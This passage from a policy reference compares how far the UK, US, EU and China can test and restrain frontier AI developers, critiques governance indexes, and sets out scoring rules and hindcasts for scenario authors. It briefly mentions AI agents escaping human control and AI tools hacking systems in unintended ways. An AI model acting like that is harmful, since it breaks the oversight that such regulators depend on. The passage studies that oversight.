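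The claim that China has few expert testers is harder to verify. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they have comparable arrangements for testing models in classified conditions. It bases this on how the institutions look from outside and gives no count of testers. The supply of researchers is probably growing. A column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that China's monthly output of frontier safety papers rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

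### Comparing four governments

The table compares China with the EU, the US and Britain on the five components of capacity, as of early December 2026. "Missing" marks a gap in the public evidence and does not mean that the government lacks the ability.

| Component | China | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Missing: comparable figures for expert staff and money | 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July | About $15m for CAISI in 2026, plus experts in other agencies | £60m and over 100 technical staff at AISI |
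| Legal powers | Assessment and filing before public launch; orders to suspend a service | Power to demand documents, run tests, order changes or a recall, and impose large fines | No federal testing law; some states require disclosure and can fine | None over frontier developers |
| Access | Compulsory tests of public services. Missing: depth of any tests for dangerous capabilities | Legal right to examine a model's weights, with no known use | Voluntary, partly in classified settings | Voluntary; interrupted in September and at least partly restored in October |
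| Information | Filings and safety assessments. Missing: what officials learn about internal models | Notice of large training runs; reports of serious incidents | Incident reports and risk summaries in California; no federal duty to report training | Whatever developers volunteer |
| Leverage | Companies dropped companion features for a deadline. Missing: effect on a frontier release | A large market. Missing: effect on a frontier release | An export letter took two models offline in hours | Little over American developers |

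China is clearly ahead of the US and Britain in legal control of what companies offer the public. The EU's powers go further in some respects, but it has barely begun to use them. For frontier risk, four of China's five entries are incomplete, so the table does not support ranking it above or below the others. A scenario author should give China two values, a high one for control of public AI services and "unknown" for control of frontier risk. A single value would make control of public services look like evidence of control of frontier risk.

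### How secrecy distorts the comparison

Secrecy can make a state look weaker than it is. If security officials tested a Chinese model for hacking skills and privately told the developer to wait a month, the public record might show only a later launch date. An author who looked for published tests would find nothing and score China's capacity too low.

It can also make a state look stronger. The CAC's notices count the services that completed the procedure, but not those that failed, gave up or never applied. If 1,300 services had applied for a filing, the 1,245 completed ones would mean a pass rate of 96%, which would suggest the procedure is a formality. If 5,000 had applied, the rate would be 25%, so the published total is consistent with either a lax regulator or a strict one.

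The usual shortcuts for missing data bias scores either against secretive states or in their favor. Suppose a state scores 2 out of 2 on three components and keeps the other two secret. Counting the secret components as zero gives an average of $6/5 = 1.2$, while leaving them out gives $6/3 = 2$. The true average could be anywhere in that range, so an open state that scores 1.5 might be ahead or behind. The scenario's author should report the range, even if that makes the scenario less tidy.

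Western governments also keep some of their AI work secret. Asia Society notes that the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have evaluated Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. British ministers decline to say which companies give AISI early access. The same coding rule should therefore apply to all four governments, and an author who assumes that the US has hidden ability has no good reason to rule it out for China.

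### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a documented case in which Chinese regulators delayed a frontier release on safety grounds. The record would need to include the model's name, the date of the intervention and proof that the developer had planned to launch sooner. If regulators delayed a model because it could help to design a pathogen, that would show that officials can detect a catastrophic risk and act on it. A delay over discussion of Tiananmen Square would only confirm that China controls content.

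The absence of such a case would prove less in China than in Britain. Suppose an author starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a government has delayed a release, and that the public would hear about a delay with probability $q$. If no report appears, the chance that a delay happened falls to

$$P = \frac{0.5(1-q)}{0.5(1-q) + 0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With $q = 0.8$ for an open country, the chance drops to about 17%. With $q = 0.1$ for a secretive country, it is still 47%, so the author learns almost nothing from silence. Both values of $q$ are guesses, but the author can state them and let readers try others.

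Published test standards would be easier to obtain. If TC260 required developers to test for dangerous capabilities and set a failure threshold, a scenario author could record that the power exists on paper, and a single refused filing would show that regulators had used it. If outside testers repeatedly found that newly filed Chinese models gave serious help with cyberattacks, that would point the other way, because either the official tests were missing the danger or officials were letting it through.

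The planned talks between Washington and Beijing might also provide some evidence. Sheehan thinks experts in such a dialogue can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even when neither side trusts the other. Outsiders would benefit only if one of the governments published what it had learned.

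## Which indicators track real ability to govern

China's count of completed filings and AISI's count of tested models are both output indicators, but neither measures how often a government made a dangerous model safer. People usually debate whether to trust inputs, such as budgets, or outputs, such as tests, but an output's usefulness as an indicator depends largely on how close it is to the result people care about.

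### From a budget to a harm avoided

A testing body turns money into safety through a chain of six links:

1. Resources: it has staff, money and computing power.
2. Activity: it tests a model.
3. Finding: the test reveals a danger.
4. Decision: an official asks or orders the developer to act.
5. Change in conduct: the developer alters or delays the model.
6. Harm avoided: an attack or accident doesn't happen.

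The first indicators, such as budgets and staff numbers, are easy to count. Most governments publish budgets every year, and a body with no staff can't do any of what the later indicators measure.

The late links, such as a developer changing a release because of a regulator, matter more but are rare. Suppose a capable regulator makes a frontier developer change a release once every two years on average, and a weaker one does so once every four years. If these events occur at random, the chance of none in a given year is $e^{-0.5} \approx 61\%$ for the capable regulator and $e^{-0.25} \approx 78\%$ for the weaker one, so a score based on a single year would usually be zero for either regulator.

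Governments and companies also keep many of these events secret, and outsiders struggle to work out what caused the rest. (Fukuyama's objection to judging governments by results applies most strongly to the last link.)

The case against relying on early links is that each one guarantees so little about the next. In an invented example, a body has a 90% chance of testing a dangerous model and a 60% chance of then finding the danger. Officials act on half of such findings, developers comply 80% of the time, and their changes prevent the harm 70% of the time. The chance that the whole chain works is

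$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.15.$$

Testing every dangerous model would raise this figure only to 0.17. If officials acted on 90% of findings instead of half, it would rise to 0.27. If a minister suppressed every finding, it would fall to zero, even with the same number of tests. Something close to this happened at CAISI in 2026, when its budget held steady but its evaluations had little influence on the export controls.

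Inputs such as budget mainly help identify governments that lack capacity, while outputs such as changes to a model's release mainly help identify those that have it. A tiny budget is good evidence that a government can't judge frontier models, but a large one is weak evidence that it can restrain a developer. A documented case of a government changing a release is strong evidence of ability, but a year without one is very weak evidence of inability.

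### What the World Internet Conference's framework counts

Of the published indexes, the readiness framework that Zeng and colleagues produced for the World Internet Conference in November 2026 is the closest to this subject because it specifically covers frontier AI. It divides readiness into six dimensions, with 22 secondary indicators and 130 tertiary ones. Researchers use public evidence to answer "yes" or "no" to every tertiary item for each of 24 countries. They then apply written conditions to place each secondary indicator in one of five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D.

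On the indicator for control over deployment, for example, a country reaches tier C if it has at least one basic arrangement, such as a filing requirement. It can reach tier A only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. The tiers don't come from adding up points, so a country can't make up for the missing action with more policy documents.

Zeng and colleagues describe countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of assessments in those tiers and the number of countries that reached them on the strongest and weakest indicators in each dimension.

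| Dimension | Share in S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 of 24) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing systems (6) |
| International coordination | 41% | Joining international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and joint exercises (7) |
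| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries do best on indicators where publishing a document or joining a committee counts for much of the score, and worst on several that require an authority to have acted.

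To see how far the framework reaches along the chain, one can sort its items by whether they record that something exists, that somebody did something, or that the action had an effect. Four of the secondary indicators contain 26 items between them:

| Secondary indicator | Existence | Activity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and regulators | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Resources and implementation | 5 | 1 | 1 |
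| Control over deployment | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Incident response | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 2 |

Some of these choices are debatable. "Actual suspension" counts as activity because the item measures whether an authority started the suspension, not whether the company obeyed. One of the two effects is corrective action after an audit of the government's own use of AI. Only the other, records of recovery or verified corrections after an incident, could show a change by a developer.

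The US and Britain both get a "yes" on the item "a national AI safety institute exists", despite the large gap between their budgets. The US would also have kept its "yes" after the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Items about published reports have a similar problem because the framework counts anything released since January 2024, so the joint tests that the American and British institutes published that year still count in August 2026.

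The framework also counts companies' work towards a country's preparedness. A developer's own safety report can supply the evidence that "domestic institutions" have tested a model. This is reasonable because Zeng and colleagues set out to measure the whole country's preparedness. But a scenario author who read the result as a measure of the US government would credit the government with tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on their own models.

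Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their results as a judgment or ranking of any country's governance capacity. They publish no total scores and write that failing to find evidence of an arrangement doesn't mean it is missing. These are good precautions, especially when assessing secretive states.

The writing group comes from Chinese institutions, including Renmin University and Zeng's Beijing-AISI, although the other co-lead is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the contributors come from many countries. Some items suit the Chinese system. For example, a country can't get above tier C for registering and auditing AI without a registration or filing scheme, which China has and many Western governments have avoided. The requirement could reflect where the team works, or it could be there because registration helps regulators find systems. Because the conditions are public, a sceptic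 can remove those items and see which tiers change.

### Why China ranks first in one index and eighth in another

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, published a ranking covering 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents another for the same year, by a Chinese team that shares members with the World Internet Conference's team.

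| | Oxford Insights | AGILE |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 195 | 40 |
| Indicators | 69 | 43 |
| Main concern | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | Whether governance keeps pace with AI development |
| United States | 1st | 2nd |
| China | 8th | 1st |

Neither index mainly measures a government's power over AI developers. The Oxford Insights index includes computing infrastructure, the maturity of the AI industry and the use of AI in public services. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) accordingly groups it with indexes of AI development and adoption, not with those on governance.

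Its "Policy Capacity" score reflects a government's national vision for AI, its commitment to that vision and its international cooperation. A government can have all of these without having anyone who could test a frontier model, so the score is less relevant than its name suggests. Britain, Egypt, Serbia and Australia all get 100, the US gets 92.5, Germany and Iran both get 84.5, and Switzerland gets 39. Serbia's 100 is no reason to think it could do AISI's work.

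Iida and colleagues think their ranking understates China because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. In January 2026 they also replaced the December 2025 edition of the index, which contained wrong scores and rankings, so anyone who uses these numbers should record which edition they came from.

AGILE moved the US from first to second mainly because President Trump had repealed Executive Order 14110. The lower rank reflected a real loss of information about training runs, but in June 2026 the same government took two frontier models offline by sending a letter. An index that tracks legislation can therefore be right to lower a country's score and still fail to measure its government's leverage.

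The findings under "governance effectiveness", one of AGILE's four pillars, concern public trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, digital inclusion, open models and academic publications. These may be worth measuring, but none of them shows whether a company obeyed a regulator. Poorer countries average slightly higher on this pillar than rich ones, at 46 to 43.

AGILE also treats low exposure to AI incidents as an advantage, but it counts documented cases, so a country could lose points by getting better at detecting and publishing incidents. The World Internet Conference's framework, by contrast, gives governments credit for documented handling of incidents. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) addresses this problem by modelling the visibility of incidents separately from their severity.

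Some index makers acknowledge these limits. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) uses 17 indicators of policy, five of civil society involvement and 15 of enabling conditions, then deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. According to its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), it measures whether policies exist and what they contain, but doesn't directly assess whether they work. The policy section of *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a Stanford index, measures the "intensity" of policy activity and public discussion, so a long debate could presumably raise a country's score even if it achieved nothing.

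The scoring in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a different problem, because a country with a "founding" AI safety institute keeps its points even if the institute loses its staff or independence. The item on regulatory bodies gives ten points for a founding institute, which is one that was among the first, eight for an established one and five for one that the government has announced.

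The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores how well governments manage their own use of AI. It has no figures for Germany or the US because they did not take part in the 2025 round.

The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* notes that some countries have strong strategy documents but weak enforcement. It also reports that countries with public governance data score much higher in AGILE, and presents this as a sign that transparency drives progress. Transparency may do so, but countries that publish more could also score higher because scorers who work from public documents can only credit what they find.

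### Three tests for an indicator

An author can check an indicator against the record before using it:

- Does it separate cases that are known to differ? A national AI strategy fails, since all 40 countries in AGILE have one.
- Did it change before the government's ability changed? An indicator that moves only afterwards can confirm a decline but can't warn of one.
- Can a government raise it without becoming more able?

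The table applies these questions to eight indicators, using events from 2023 to early December 2026.

| Indicator | Separates known cases? | Moved before ability changed? | Can rise without more ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety institute exists | No; "yes" for both Britain and the US | No; still "yes" after CAISI had to stop publishing | Easily, by renaming an office |
| Testing body's annual budget | Yes; AISI has over five times as much as CAISI | No; CAISI's funding held steady in 2026 | Yes, if the body can't hire evaluators |
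| Legal powers in force | Yes; the EU has powers that Britain lacks | Yes; the EU's began three weeks before it first used them | Yes, if nobody can apply the law |
| Running total of models tested | Poorly; AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations | No; AISI's figure stayed at "over 30" | Easily, by testing weak models |
| Early access to each leading developer's newest model | Yes; AISI got Gemini 4 Argon but not Mythos 5.1 | No; it changed at the same time, in September 2026 | Yes, by accepting shallow access |
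| Publication of inconvenient findings | Yes; AISI published a warning after CAISI's reports had stopped | Partly; CAISI's reports stopped four months before news that three senior officials would leave | With some difficulty, by publishing mild criticism |
| Fines and ordered changes | No; none known for the EU, with large powers, or Britain, with none | No; they follow an offence | Yes, by punishing trivial offences |
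| A developer changed a release because of the government | Yes; the US limited GPT-5.6, and no similar British case is known | No; it shows ability that already existed | Yes, by blocking harmless models |

None of the eight indicators passes all three tests. Legal powers do best on timing, but they are easy to overstate when a government can't yet use them, as with the EU's right to examine model weights. Access to the newest models is the most useful measure of AISI's current position, though it gave no warning before September. Budget is useful as a minimum requirement and for comparing countries, but not as a measure of independence.

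These verdicts rest on few events. Several table cells are based only on CAISI's bad year, and a different example could change them. The evidence for leadership turnover as an early warning is mixed. CAISI lost its director two months before its reports stopped, but AISI also changed leaders and kept publishing.

The third test is the hardest to pass, because any indicator becomes easier to manipulate once a government knows people track it. Developers can manipulate disclosure delay in much the same way. Pairing indicators helps, because a government that wants to look strong can easily test more weak models but will find it harder to also show that developers fixed serious faults as a result.

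### When a regulator rarely punishes anyone

A low number of sanctions, such as the European Commission's lack of AI fines so far, can mean that a regulator is weak or that companies obey it because they expect it to catch violations.

Suppose companies in each of two countries have 100 opportunities a year to break a safety rule. The first country's regulator catches 90% of offences, so companies commit only two. The second country's regulator catches 5%, and companies commit 40. Both regulators impose about two penalties a year, even though the second country has 20 times as many offences.

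Random inspections would distinguish the two countries. If inspectors thoroughly examined 20 of the 100 occasions, chosen at random, they would expect to find eight offences in the second country and fewer than one in the first. They would need to be better than the second regulator's usual staff, or borrowed from elsewhere.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers a rough version of this check. The state compared the number of incidents the company had reported publicly with the larger number it allegedly admitted to investigators. The method is sound, but the sample is one company that was already in trouble.

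Indexes tend to treat sanctions as a sign of strength. In the World Internet Conference's framework, a country reaches the top tier for laws only if an authority has penalised or banned a specific AI product, or made a similar decision about one. A government would therefore miss the top tier if every company obeyed its rules. The framework handles emergencies better because it accepts an exercise in place of a real incident. Regulators could test enforcement the same way, by rehearsing a recall with a developer and timing how long the model stays available.

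### Records that would show which indicators work

The most useful record would follow every government test along the chain. A testing body could publish it once a year, without naming the models and after a delay that protects security. In this invented example, two bodies have done the same amount of testing:

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 40 | 40 |
| Serious dangers found | 12 | 12 |
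| Requests or orders to developers | 10 | 2 |
| Changes before release | 8 | 1 |

Several years of these figures would largely settle whether early links can stand in for late ones. If about two-thirds of serious findings led to changes every year, whatever the politics, the number of findings would be a good substitute for the number of changes. But if the share fell from two-thirds to a twelfth when a new minister arrived, an author would have to measure decisions directly.

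Even a change to a model doesn't prove that anyone is safer, since the developer might have made it anyway. A testing body that can't examine every model thoroughly could choose at random which models get a long test and which get a short one. Researchers would then count the serious faults that outsiders found in the 90 days after each release. Fewer faults in the models given long tests would be good evidence that the longer tests helped. With only a dozen or so frontier releases a year, this might take several years, and officials would reasonably refuse to choose the test length at random for an especially worrying model.

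Household-level evidence would be even harder to collect. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the literature on AI capacity covers states and international bodies but does not examine whether any improvement reaches ordinary homes. For frontier AI, that might mean checking whether a warning from AISI led a local hospital to fix its software before an attack.

The World Internet Conference could help sooner. Its researchers recorded a source, date and web address for each item in each country, and plan a new report every year. If they published those records, outsiders could check whether the tiers for August 2026 predicted what regulators did in 2027. An item would deserve more weight if countries that scored "yes" on it later secured more changes from developers than similar countries that scored "no".

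## Setting scenario values and checking them against 2023–2026

An author who needs values for 2030 can't wait for several years of new test records. They can instead score governments by written rules, see how far the scores moved between 2023 and 2026, and use those movements to judge where the scores could be in 2030. The example here covers the UK, the US federal government and the EU (represented by the European Commission). The scores are this reference's own, and no government or index has endorsed them.

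### A coding sheet for the five components

Each component gets a score from 0 to 3 on a given date. "Leading developer" means OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | No public body tests frontier models | A named body has staff for it | Its published budget is at least $50m a year | At least $100m a year and 100 technical staff |
| Legal powers | No law applies to developers | Only general laws apply, such as privacy law | An AI law lets a public body demand documents | An AI law also lets it test models, order changes and stop a release, with fines for refusal |
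| Access | None in the past 12 months | Occasional and voluntary: one leading developer shared a model before release | Regular and voluntary: at least two did | Guaranteed by law before release, and used in the past 12 months |
| Information | Nothing beyond what the public hears | Developers share some safety information voluntarily | A law requires notice of large training runs or of serious incidents | A law requires both and penalises silence |
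| Leverage | Neither a customer nor a market that developers value | A customer or a valued market | A leading developer's parent company has its headquarters there | In the past 12 months the government got a leading developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model without using an AI law |

Powers count from the day a public body can use them. President Biden's 2023 order on training runs counts only toward the information score, because otherwise one order would raise two scores. If no annual budget figure is available, the body gets the lower score.

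The money thresholds are arbitrary, and changing them can change a country's score. AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, so a top threshold of $80 million would have given the UK a 3 for resources in 2026. The first step for leverage is also easy to reach, since nearly every rich country would get a 1.

### Scores for three governments

"Late 2026" means 30 November.

**United Kingdom**

| Component | End 2023 | End 2024 | End 2025 | Late 2026 |
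|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 1: AISI opened in November | 1: AISI was testing, but no annual budget counted | 2: £66m originally allocated | 2: £60m |
| Legal powers | 1: privacy law only | 1: no change | 1: no change | 1: new cyber powers not yet usable |
| Access | 0: promises at Bletchley | 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 2: minister confirmed tests before release | 2: Mythos, Fable and Gemini 4 Argon |
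| Information | 1: voluntary | 1: voluntary | 1: voluntary | 1: voluntary |
| Leverage | 1: customer and market | 1: no change | 1: no change | 1: no change |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

**United States (federal)**

| Component | End 2023 | End 2024 | End 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 1: institute founded in November | 1: $10m | 1: $10m | 1: about $15m |
| Legal powers | 1: general laws only | 1: no change | 1: no change | 1: no change |
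| Access | 0: no known test before release | 2: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | 2: work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued | 2: agreements extended to three more developers |
| Information | 2: order required notice of training runs | 2: order still in force | 1: Trump revoked it in January | 1: voluntary |
| Leverage | 2: home of the leading developers' parent companies | 2: no change | 2: no change | 3: export letter took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline |
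| Total | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

**European Union**

| Component | End 2023 | End 2024 | End 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 0: no testing body | 1: AI Office hiring specialists | 1: no change | 1: 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| Legal powers | 1: privacy law only | 1: AI Act adopted, powers unusable | 1: duties applied, enforcement did not | 3: enforcement began in August |
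| Access | 0: none known | 0: none known | 0: none known | 0: right to evaluate models, no known use |
| Information | 0: no reporting duty | 0: duties not yet in force | 2: reporting duties began in August | 3: penalties available |
| Leverage | 1: large market | 1: no change | 1: no change | 1: no change |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The UK's score for legal powers is the most likely to change next. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Accounts of its scope differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise them for refusing. Miller, in *Cyber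 security*, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lose control of an AI agent. Miller reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

On the broad reading, the UK's score would rise to 2 once officials could use the power. On the narrow reading, it might stay at 1 if officials could question only the companies that use the agent, not its developer. The government has also promised to look at how companies could report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but this is still a plan, so it doesn't affect the information score.

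Two US announcements from autumn 2026 do not change the scores. The White House accord is voluntary, including the companies' promise to stop their tools from hacking systems in unintended ways. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force will coordinate federal work on AI and report to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Coordinating federal work does not add a testing budget or any power over developers.

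The sheet does not score independence, which is a more serious gap. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI six months earlier. This and the end of CAISI's published assessments greatly changed how the centre worked, yet none of its government's five scores fell in 2026. An author who thinks independence matters should add it as a sixth component.

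### Adding, taking the minimum and multiplying

With component scores $s_1$ to $s_5$, the three usual ways to get a single number are the sum, the minimum and the geometric mean:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i, \qquad M = \min_i s_i, \qquad G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{5} s_i\right)^{1/5}.$$

The sum lets high scores make up for low ones, while the minimum reflects only the lowest score. The geometric mean is in between, except that a single zero makes the result zero.

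| Late 2026 | UK | US | EU | EU after one voluntary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1.32 | 1.43 | 0 | 1.55 |

The EU ties with the US for first place on the sum, but comes last on the minimum and the geometric mean because it scores zero for access. The final column shows how fragile that last place is, which a ranking alone would hide. If one leading developer had shared one model with the AI Office before release, the EU would have moved from last to first on the geometric mean.

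The better solution is to decide which components can replace each other. Leverage can often replace legal powers, as it did when the Commerce Department's letter took two models offline without an AI statute. Money cannot replace access, because even skilled testers can do little without a model to test. Access and information partly overlap, since a government can use either to learn what developers have built.

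The definition of capacity as learning, judging and putting a decision into effect suggests a formula that follows this logic. With $R$ for resources, $L$ for legal powers, $A$ for access, $I$ for information and $V$ for leverage,

$$K = \min\big(\max(A, I),\ R,\ \max(L, V)\big).$$

In late 2026 all three governments score 1. The UK is weak at putting decisions into effect, while the US and the EU are short of resources for judging models. One more point for resources would raise the US or EU score to 2, but the UK would need a point for legal powers or leverage instead.

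The formula allows imperfect substitutes. Developers' reports can't give the AI Office all the information a test would, and no test of a released model would have revealed the Medicare break-in, which involved an internal model. An author who rejects these substitutions can replace both maximums with minimums, which lowers the EU's result to 0 and leaves the UK's and the US's at 1.

### What two coders would disagree about

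One coder produced the scores above, so nobody knows yet how well a second would agree. To find out, two people should score the same documents separately and compare results only at the end. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of scores on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

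Suppose the rule for access read only "none", "occasional and voluntary", "regular and voluntary" and "guaranteed by law". In this invented test, the first coder gives the 12 access scores in the tables. The second differs on three:

- The UK gets a 1 for 2023, because Google DeepMind had allowed AISI some access by the following April.
- The UK gets a 1 for late 2026, because September's interruption made its access look occasional.
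- The EU gets a 3 for late 2026, because the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models.

The coders agree on nine of 12 scores, so $p_o = 0.75$. The first used 0 and 2 six times each, while the second used 0 four times and 2 five times, which gives

$$p_e = \frac{6 \times 4 + 6 \times 5}{12^2} = 0.375, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.375}{0.625} = 0.6.$$

Researchers often want an agreement score of at least 0.8. Weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps more heavily, is 0.56 here because the coders are three points apart on the EU.

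Each disagreement comes from wording missing from the rule. The phrase "in the past 12 months" settles the first, because a test the following spring can't count for 2023. Requiring "at least two" developers settles the second. To settle the third, the rule must specify whether an unused right counts as access. In the sheet it doesn't, but counting it would also be defensible and would raise the EU's total from 8 to 11.

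Coders should calculate agreement separately for each component. If these two had agreed on all the other 48 scores, they would have matched on 57 of 60, or 95%, and the poor rule for scoring access would have been easy to miss. Coders can also agree on scores that are wrong, since two careful people who read the same press releases will both miss a secret test.

### Would the method have worked at the end of 2023?

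Between the end of 2023 and late 2026, the 15 component scores had three chances each to change. They rose eight times, fell once and stayed the same 36 times. The country totals changed like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| US | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| EU | +1 | +2 | +3 |

A simple way to project the totals is to draw one of these nine changes at random for each year from 2027 to 2030 and add the four draws. Leaving out roughly the lowest and highest tenth of the possible results gives a rise of 2 to 8 points. That puts the UK between 9 and 15 in 2030, and the US and the EU between 10 and 15, where 15 is the top of the scale.

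The hindcast uses the same method to predict 2026 from what was known at the end of 2023. The only changes on record then were those during 2023. No government had a frontier testing body at the end of 2022, so the rules give totals for that date of 2 for the UK, 3 for the US and 2 for the EU. The changes during 2023 were therefore +2, +3 and 0. Three draws from these changes, trimmed in the same way, also give a rise of 2 to 8 points.

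| | Total, end 2023 | Predicted for 2026 | Actual, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 4 | 6–12 | 7 |
| US | 6 | 8–14 | 8 |
| EU | 2 | 4–10 | 8 |

The method's ranges included all three results, while a forecast of no change would have missed all three. This is weak support for the method, because each range includes seven of the 16 possible totals and the US result was at the bottom of its range. No component had fallen during 2023, so the method would have given every component a zero chance of falling, yet in January 2025 the US lost its duty to report training runs. The US total did not show this loss because access had improved in the meantime.

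The hindcast is also easier than a real forecast because the rules date from 2026. An author in December 2023 might have defined leverage by chip supplies and government contracts and never thought of an export letter about a finished model.

The range for 2030 is harder to believe than the hindcast. It implies that no government's capacity will stay the same over four years, because much of the record comes from a period when governments were founding institutions and their capacity was almost certain to rise. The changes also aren't independent. Three of the EU's four component rises came from one law, and the British and American rises in access came from joint tests of the same two models.

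Using only the British and American changes since the end of 2024 (+1, 0, −1 and +1) gives a change of −1 to +3 by 2030, or 6 to 10 for the UK. But neither country passed a frontier AI statute in those years, so this cautious version leaves out the kind of event that raised the EU's score. The most defensible range runs from the bottom of this version to the top of the first, which is 6 to 15 for the UK and 7 to 15 for the US and the EU. That range is very wide, but data from three governments over three years can't support a narrower one.

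A fall in at least one component should be an ordinary part of a 2030 scenario. Scores above zero had 37 chances to fall and did so once, a rate of 2.7%. With five components over four years, a government has about 20 such chances, and the probability of at least one fall is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{36}{37}\right)^{20} \approx 42\%.$$

A rate based on one event is little more than a guess, but the American experience makes zero a worse one.

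### How earlier scenarios did on government action

People have graded AI scenarios quite carefully, but mostly on the technology. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The written commentary in the grading report doesn't grade any government action. In one passage it reviews, OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests, but the comment on that passage covers only hacking and biological weapons.

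The omission is understandable. If a benchmark score reaches its predicted level late, a grader can calculate how much slower progress was than predicted. Government action can't be summarized as a single pace, because a government may act early, not at all, or in the opposite direction.

Two other reviews do look at government. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by a forecasting company that contributed to the original timeline forecast, compares passages of the scenario with events. The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an independent project, rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and finds that predictions on safety, security and governance are holding up better than those on capabilities. It describes relations between the US defence department and AI companies as developing earlier than predicted.

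The table compares claims from several scenarios with events up to November 2026. The first claim comes from a scenario Kokotajlo published in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* checked against events.

| Claim about government | Scenario's date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2021): the US restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Right event, wrong date |
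| *AI 2027*: the Pentagon greatly expands direct contracting with the leading developer | Early 2026 | Agreement with Anthropic in July 2025; ban from February 2026 | Early, then reversed |
| *AI 2027*: the developer sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" | May 2027 | The government blacklisted a whole company | Not yet due; a loose match |
| *AI 2027*: the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power | Late 2027 | The Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions | Not yet due |
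| CFG: at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding agreement | Varies by scenario | None known | Not met so far |
| GO-Science: allies get access to the best models months after US officials | By 2030 | The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from AISI, then relented | Briefly similar |

The last two claims are parts of scenarios, not forecasts, so it wouldn't count against their creators if events didn't match them. GO-Science excludes British intervention altogether, so it makes no claim about its own government that we could check.

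The Pentagon case shows why grading a prediction as "running early" can be too generous. *AI 2027* was right that the defence department would want frontier models, and the contract came sooner than in the scenario. But in the scenario the relationship grows closer, while in reality the government tried to drive Anthropic out of federal work within eight months. A grader who checks only whether a contract exists would mark the prediction correct. FutureSearch compares the blacklisting to the sidelining of safety sympathisers. The comparison captures the political mood, but it likens a public dispute over contract terms to a purge inside a company.

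In 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to develop more slowly than in *AI 2027*, partly because they expected governments to intervene. Governments did intervene in 2026, but the recall of Fable lasted 18 days and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. Neither was long enough to slow development much.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. The same trade-off applies to government capacity. A forecast that "the state becomes more involved" would have been correct in 2026 but too vague to inform any decision.

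### Writing low, middle and high values for 2030

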